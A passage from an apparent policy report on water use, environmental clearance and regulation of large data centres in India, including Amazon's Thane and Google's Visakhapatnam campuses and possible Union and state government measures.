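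Uttar Pradesh's draft policy offers data centres this kind of protection by promising "uninterrupted 24x7" water, according to DW. But CEEW's Prateek Aggarwal told DW that there is no official estimate of how much water data centres use in the Delhi region, which includes the state's main hub at Noida.

Mumbai already supplies its data centres with industrial water from the same lakes that provide its drinking water, a municipal official told The Indian Express. Those lakes fell below 7% of capacity in June 2026, according to Rajshekhar. Small operators (below 5 MW) may also compete directly with households because, according to CEEW and Systemiq, they rely mainly on municipal water for cooling. Each uses little water, but residents are less likely to hear about them than about a campus the size of Amazon's.

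Whether Amazon's data centre in Thane would worsen the city's water shortage depends on its cooling design. The water that Amazon says its staff will use would make little difference, but taking 12 million litres of drinking water a day for cooling would increase the city's shortage of 31 million litres a day by more than a third.

Data centres could also run short of water. Sahana Goswami of the research group WRI India warned in the BBC's report that a lack of cooling water in peak summer could shut them down, disrupting banks, hospitals and transport. A state that guarantees their water supply is therefore also protecting these services. It could avoid having to choose between data centres and other water users by requiring cooling systems that can run without water during a drought.

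### Treated sewage and seawater

Praveen Ramamurthy, a water recycling expert at the Indian Institute of Science, told the BBC that India should require data centres to use treated or other non-potable water for cooling. Amazon plans to cool some of its newest data centres in Mumbai and Hyderabad with recycled sewage, and says most of the sewage water in those cities goes unused. Navi Mumbai's municipal commissioner plans to supply data centres with treated water that would otherwise flow into the creek.

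Treated sewage is a good choice for cooling data centres on the coast, where it would often otherwise be discharged into the sea. Inland, people downstream may already depend on it. Bengaluru pumps treated sewage to refill lakes in the dry district of Kolar, and a data centre that took that water would leave less for farmers there. Operators also need water of consistent quality, because poorly treated sewage corrodes pipes, leaves scale and feeds bacteria.

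Desalination can serve coastal sites without taking anyone's fresh water. At about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 litres, producing 43 MLD would take around 6 MW, less than 1% of a 1 GW campus's own demand. If the water cost ₹70 per 1,000 litres, the annual bill would be about ₹110 crore. Andhra Pradesh's discount of ₹1 a unit of electricity would be worth about ₹700 crore a year to a campus drawing 1 GW at 80% load, until the discount reached its cap. A large developer could therefore afford desalinated water, though the plant would need a safe way to dispose of its salty waste.

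Companies have little financial reason to choose these sources, because ordinary water is usually cheaper and, as Laudisio and colleagues note, a small part of operating costs. The public may also pay to deliver that water. Rajshekhar points out that Andhra Pradesh has to invest in the canal that will carry Godavari water to Visakhapatnam, and then in delivering the water to each data centre.

Amazon also pays for projects that replenish water elsewhere, and says it returned 120% of what its Indian operations used in 2025. Labanya Prakash Jena, a sustainable finance consultant, told Down To Earth that restoring a lake elsewhere cannot offset depletion in Whitefield, a technology district of Bengaluru. One Amazon project is in the Vaitarna basin, which helps supply Mumbai, so it is more useful to the city than a restored lake in another state. It is due for completion in 2027 and should replenish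 1.3 billion litres a year.

### Whether the promise covers the next building

Google and Amazon both say their disputed campuses will not use water for cooling, and there is no good evidence that either company plans otherwise for the first buildings. Google told AFP that it chose air cooling because its own study had found pressure on the local watershed (Singh, 2026, *Google defends $15 billion Vizag AI hub amid water concerns, protests*). That finding supports both the residents' view that water is scarce and Google's case that it has responded. Google does not seem to have published the study.

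Amazon's wording has varied. In July it said the Thane campus would not use *potable* water for cooling (Sayyed 2026, *Thane*). That wording would have allowed treated sewage, but Amazon later said the campus would use no water for cooling. Business Today's *AWS plans treated sewage water for cooling at future India data centres* reports that an Amazon Web Services director said new Indian data centres "with different cooling requirements" would use recycled sewage. He was speaking about India generally, so this doesn't contradict the promise for Thane, but it shows that Amazon's present practice is not a permanent policy.

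A company is unlikely to change the cooling in a finished building, because replacing the system can be very expensive and disrupt the servers. There is a greater risk that it will choose evaporative cooling for a later phase of construction. By then it may have hotter chips, less spare electricity and a new supply of recycled water, all of which could make that choice more attractive.

A limit on water is therefore better protection than a description of the equipment. The clearances for Tarluvada and Rambilli allow 446,000 litres of fresh water a day, which at a WUE of 1.8 is enough to cool only about 10 MW of computers by evaporation. Amazon's 125,000 litres would cool about 3 MW. Neither company could switch a large campus to evaporative cooling without obtaining much more water. The promise covers new buildings if officials hold the total fixed when a campus expands, but it may cover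 only the first phase if they approve more water with each one.

Metering water use could settle most of the argument. India already has a national standard for calculating water usage effectiveness (WUE), according to ETV Bharat, but Malik and Elango found no requirement to report water use. Amazon can evidently produce the data, since it now shows customers its water withdrawals in each cloud region, according to WaterWorld's *AWS adds water withdrawal reporting to sustainability dashboard*. Yet the Amazon Web Services fact sheet for India has dashes instead of WUE figures for Mumbai and Hyderabad. The dashes may mean that the sites use no cooling water, in which case publishing a zero would help Amazon's case.

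A useful report would give each campus's monthly water use, its use on the busiest day, and its computers' electricity use. It would also give separate totals for piped water, boreholes, tankers and recycled sewage, because metering only the city's pipe would miss tanker deliveries. In Thane, the most useful readings will be from the first hot May after the second phase opens. About 125,000 litres a day would support Amazon's account, while several million would mean that the campus had started using water for cooling.

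## Who can make developers and states comply

Indian officials can already refuse a large data centre, approve it with conditions, or cancel its environmental clearance if the developer gave false information. But most of these officials work for, or owe their appointments to, state governments that compete for the projects.

### How a data centre gets approved

Besides land, a developer needs the local authority to approve its building plans and the discom or transmission company to connect it to the grid. A large building also needs clearance from a state environmental authority. The state pollution control board enforces the water and air pollution laws and normally must consent to both construction and operation.

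These approvals are largely independent. Under the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change's *Environment Impact Assessment Notification 2006 and Subsequent Amendments* (2006), the environmental authority doesn't wait for other clearances unless the law or a technical reason requires it. A campus can therefore get environmental clearance before anyone has confirmed that the grid can supply it, although NITI Aayog wants states to check power and water first.

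A developer that wants to pump groundwater also needs a permit from the Central Ground Water Authority or, in some states, a state body. The Union water ministry issued the current guidelines in September 2020 and updated them in March 2023, according to NDTV's *In Parliament, Centre Lists Water Usage, Environmental Norms For Data Centres*. The permit is little help in the two main disputes because it covers wells, while Google's campus is supposed to use piped river water and Amazon's is supposed to use mainly treated sewage.

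### Why data centres count as buildings

Kirti Vardhan Singh, the junior environment minister, told the Rajya Sabha on 6 August 2026 that AI data centres "do not, per se, require Environmental Clearance", according to Akshita Singh's *AI data centres don't need standalone environmental clearance, says govt*. He had given much the same answer in April, according to Down To Earth's *As told to Parliament (April 2, 2026)* (2026). Data centres need clearance only if they are large enough to fall under the rules for buildings and townships.

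| Project | Clearance | Environmental impact assessment | Public hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building under 20,000 square metres of floor space | Not needed | No | No |
| Building of 20,000 to just under 150,000 square metres | State authority | No | No |
| Township or "area development" project of at least 150,000 square metres of floor space or 50 hectares of land | State authority | Yes | No |

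Tarluvada and Rambilli each have around 149,000 square metres of floor space, just below the level that would require an assessment. But the two sites cover about 108 and 71 hectares respectively, and Adavivaram covers about 65, so all three exceed the 50-hectare limit. The state can argue that this limit applies only to townships and area development projects, and that a data centre is a building. That is harder to argue for a site that the developer calls a "data centre park". Amazon's site in Thane covers only about 22 hectares, so it probably needed an assessment because of its floor space.

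Floor space is becoming a worse measure as computers draw more power. Bhushan cites CBRE's count of 1,530 MW in 23 million square feet of Indian data centres, or about 1,000 watts per square metre if cooling and other equipment add 40% to the power drawn. At that density, a data centre needs environmental clearance once it draws about 20 MW, but one with the density of the two Visakhapatnam parks could draw nearly 110 MW without clearance and over 800 MW without an impact assessment. An operator that fitted more powerful computers into an existing building might not need a new clearance unless the existing one limited its electricity use.

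The application form for building projects covers many of the protesters' concerns. Developers must say whether the project will divert water from other users, create a heat island or add to the effects of other projects nearby. They must also describe the noise from their generators. This is a weak check because developers answer the questions themselves. The state's expert committee can visit the site and ask for more information, but without an impact assessment it may have little else to compare the answers with.

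### No public hearing at any size

Even a data centre that needs a full impact assessment doesn't need a public hearing, because the ministry's rules exempt building and township projects. The exemption has been in its present form since December 2009, and it helps explain why Thane's residents could read an assessment of Amazon's project but had no official hearing at which to question it. Classifying the Visakhapatnam sites as area development projects would have given residents an assessment but no hearing.

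A developer must advertise its clearance in newspapers and send copies to local bodies, which display them for 30 days. This happens after the decision has been made, so Amazon's newspaper announcements in Thane met a legal duty but couldn't give residents a say.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent change affects projects near wildlife sanctuaries. Under a provision called the General Condition, many kinds of projects within 5 km of a protected area are appraised by the Union government instead of a state. The National Green Tribunal ruled in August 2024 that this provision also applied to buildings, according to CaseMine. The environment ministry responded in January 2025 with an amendment stating that it did not.

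In August 2025, in *Vanashakti v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court of India upheld the amendment's rule that states appraise building projects however close they are to protected areas, Shukla, Saboo and Bhalerao explain in *Supreme Court holds State authorities responsible for grant of environmental clearances*. The court struck down a separate exemption for industrial sheds and educational buildings, which a data centre developer might have tried to use. In a later case, it confirmed that the rest of the amendment is in force, according to Verdictum.

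This is a serious problem for Boddu Ganga Rao's argument that Google's sites should have gone to the Union government because of the Kambalakonda sanctuary. Thyagarajan reports that he makes the argument in his appeal against the Adavivaram clearance. He would probably have to persuade the tribunal that a data centre is not a building project. His complaints about streams and forest permission do not depend on the General Condition. For any project within 10 km of a sanctuary, the application form also requires a map authenticated by the state's chief wildlife warden, with the warden's comments. The tribunal could check whether the developer submitted them.

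In July 2026 the ministry allowed a standing body of officials to take over when a state's environmental authority or expert committee stops functioning, for example because its members' terms have expired. The body can serve for six months, with one possible extension of up to six more. Mondaq's *Introduction Of Standing Bodies For Uninterrupted Environmental Clearance* says that states' delays in appointing members had left projects waiting and overloaded the Union government with their applications.

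Down To Earth's *The Centre's restructuring of India's environmental clearance procedure raises a big question* objects that five of the six members of the new standing committee hold their seats because of their government posts and need not meet the usual standards of environmental expertise. The change solves a real problem, but it could let a state that was slow to appoint experts have its own officials review a data centre that its chief minister had promised to build.

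The Supreme Court was stricter about timing. On 29 July it affirmed that the government cannot use an executive order to bypass the requirement to get clearance before work starts, according to Hindustan Times' *How India's law on retrospective environmental clearances evolved* (2026). The ministry's rules forbid preparing the land, as well as building on it, before clearance. If workers did level ground at Adavivaram in February, as the Human Rights Forum alleges, the June clearance would not make that work lawful.

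### Hearings or speed

Environmental campaigners want the Union government to treat data centres as more than buildings. Pulipaka's *Data Centres Will Add To Summer Heat, Public Hearing Must* (2026) reports that Donthi Narasimha Reddy, an environmental policy expert in Telangana, wants the government to make impact assessments mandatory for them. The News Minute's *No separate environmental clearance framework for AI data centres* reports that the government has indicated it has no such plan.

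Operators told The Economic Times that differing state rules on buildings, power and approvals can stretch a project that "should take a year" to three years or more, according to Outlook Business. They want more consistent rules, though not necessarily stricter ones.

A hearing would add less delay than this dispute suggests. The pollution control board has 45 days to hold one and send in its report. If it does not, a different agency gets another 45. Preparing an impact assessment takes longer, particularly if engineers have to measure air or water in several seasons, but a developer could do much of that work while it waits for a substation. Andhra Pradesh cleared Tarluvada and Rambilli in nine days, although the rules allow 105, so it could have examined them more closely and still met the deadline.

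Residents could not veto a project at a hearing. The developer would have to address their main environmental concerns in its final assessment, but the authority could still approve the project. The Union government can also exempt projects that involve "strategic considerations" from hearings. NITI Aayog's description of data centres as "strategic infrastructure" does not trigger that exemption, but a minister who wanted to avoid hearings might cite it.

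New York has been much stricter than either side in India seems to expect. In July 2026 it stopped new data centres of 50 MW or more for a year while regulators wrote rules for them. An Indian state could try the same, but developers could build in neighbouring states instead. A national requirement for hearings would avoid that problem because it would apply in every state.

### Whether NITI Aayog's framework has any force

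NITI Aayog's framework is voluntary, and by early December 2026, about seven weeks after its launch, no state appeared to have announced adopting it. A state might need months to revise its policy, so it was still too early to call the framework a failure.

The proposed MeitY audit of operators' promises has a similar weakness. The Indian Express describes what MeitY would check, but no published account names a law that would let its auditors enter a site, demand records or penalise an operator. A state could solve this by contract, requiring a developer to accept the audit in return for incentives and stopping payment if the developer refused. This would not work if the developer took no incentives or the state did not want an audit.

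The best argument for voluntary criteria is that they help a state refuse a bad deal. An official who thinks a project needs too much water can cite a national document instead of a personal opinion. Developers may benefit too. According to EdexLive, NITI Aayog says the framework will "reduce implementation risks". This is plausible for power, and a state that requires a power plan may even attract careful investors.

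Competition between states discourages them from enforcing the parts of the framework that cost developers money. A developer gains nothing from a smaller subsidy and may lose money by using desalinated water instead of cheap river water. A state that insists on these conditions may lose projects to a neighbour that does not, and Maharashtra has already relaxed its green power rule. States are therefore likely to adopt the power checks more readily than the limits on subsidies and water.

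### The dispute over certification

MeitY's testing and certification directorate has drafted a national certification scheme for data centres. Officials say common norms on land use, security and power would simplify state rules and protect critical infrastructure. A consultation paper from the telecom regulator, TRAI (2021), already included annexes on certification and on the approvals that data centres need, and TRAI later recommended national norms.

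Nasscom, the technology industry's trade body, objects that the draft treats a company's own server rooms, a colocation building and a hyperscale campus alike. It wants a voluntary scheme that has tiers based on risk and recognises the global certificates many operators already hold. Without that recognition, it says, those operators would have to pay for two sets of audits. Outlook Business reports that officials had not decided whether certification would be compulsory.

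Participants in the consultations said that smaller and mid-sized operators would benefit from clear, fixed standards, while hyperscale companies usually follow their own (Storyboard18, *Data centre certification framework to be tweaked for AI readiness*, 2025). By December 2025 MeitY was reworking the certification scheme to suit AI data centres, and an official said it could become part of the national policy.

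Nasscom has a good case on security and reliability, where customers such as banks already demand certificates and can choose another operator. Its case is weaker on water and electricity, because the people affected are neighbours and other consumers, who have no such choice. MeitY could accept global certificates for security and reliability and make reporting on water and electricity compulsory. Certification would speed up projects only if states accepted it in place of some of their own checks, since it would otherwise add another approval.

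India already has the standards it needs for such reports. The Bureau of Indian Standards has published methods for measuring power usage effectiveness (PUE), water usage effectiveness (WUE), carbon usage effectiveness and cooling efficiency, according to Indian Infrastructure. But the PUE method does not set a maximum, and Indian Standards are voluntary unless the government makes them compulsory. MeitY cited these standards in Parliament as part of the "framework" for AI infrastructure without saying that data centres must follow them.

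### What the Union government could require

The environment ministry has the most direct power over developers. It can amend its own notification to create a category for data centres that requires an impact assessment and a hearing, with thresholds in megawatts or litres of water instead of floor space. It would not need a new Act or the states' consent. The July 2026 amendment took about four months from draft to final rule. So did a November amendment that let states appraise larger mines, reported in Business Standard's *States can now appraise non-coal mining projects spread over 500 hectares* (2026).

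However, both amendments gave state bodies more to do, and a data centre category would still leave much of the enforcement to them. State governments nominate the three members of the authority that grants clearance, one of whom is a serving state official. The Union government could appraise the largest campuses itself, but that would add to the workload it has been trying to reduce. New rules would have little effect on campuses that already have clearance, unless they expand.

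The Central Electricity Authority (CEA) can set technical standards for grid connection that apply in every state. It could require large data centres to stay connected through brief voltage dips, share live consumption data and be able to cut their load. These requirements would address the grid operator's fear of "silent exits" and give legal force to NITI Aayog's demand-response proposal. The Union government also plans interstate transmission lines. By February 2025, planners had designed transmission for data centres at Navi Mumbai and at Shadnagar in Telangana, according to the Ministry of Power's *Regarding the power demand of operational and upcoming data centres in India* (2025). The government could ask developers for a deposit before planning such lines. Grid rules can't limit how much water a data centre uses, and they don't set the price it pays for electricity.

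Efficiency rules could apply to existing data centres as well as new ones. The Energy Conservation Act of 2001 lets the Union government designate large energy users, which must then report their consumption and undergo energy audits. Designating data centres would give audits of their electricity use a legal basis, which MeitY's proposed audit lacks. The Union government also writes model energy codes for buildings, but depends on states to adopt and enforce them.

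In *Powering the AI Era*, NITI Aayog staff members Bajpai and Mothkoor, writing in a personal capacity, call for compulsory PUE reporting and limits that tighten over time. They suggest that new data centres start with a PUE below 1.5 and move towards 1.2–1.3 by 2030. They note that the government tried a limit of 1.35 in tenders for AI computing, but partly relaxed it after the industry objected.

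A PUE limit on its own could make the water problem worse. Amazon's air-cooled data centres in Mumbai and Hyderabad would meet the first PUE limit but fail the later one, while its Jakarta sites, which use much more water, would meet both. An operator in a dry Indian city could therefore comply by switching to evaporative cooling. The government should set limits on PUE and WUE together, and allow a higher PUE where water is scarce.

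Tax conditions are easier to enforce because a company that breaks them loses money. The existing tax holiday is for foreign cloud companies, but the government could limit it to those that use data centres with published water and power figures. Cloud companies would then pass the requirement on to their landlords. Adding conditions now would upset companies that have already planned around the holiday, and would miss data centres that serve only Indian firms. The separate 20-year exemption that MeitY proposed for developers is a better opportunity, since the government has not yet granted it. EY points to Singapore, which links approvals for new capacity to efficiency and green energy. Unlike Singapore, India has states that compete with each other, so a tax condition may be the closest it can get to that approach.

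The Union government has less control over who pays for the grid. It can draft model tariffs with minimum payments for large data centres, and the Electricity Act requires state regulators to be guided by national tariff policy. But regulators set the tariffs, and a state can offset a higher tariff with a discount funded from its own budget.

None of these powers would directly stop a state from offering too much land or money. To do that, the Union government would probably have to give states a financial incentive, as it did from 2021, when it let them borrow up to an extra 0.5% of their economic output if they carried out power-sector reforms. It could offer similar terms to states that publish their data centre agreements and the full cost of the incentives. A state expecting a very large investment might still decline, but its voters would know it had chosen to keep the terms secret.
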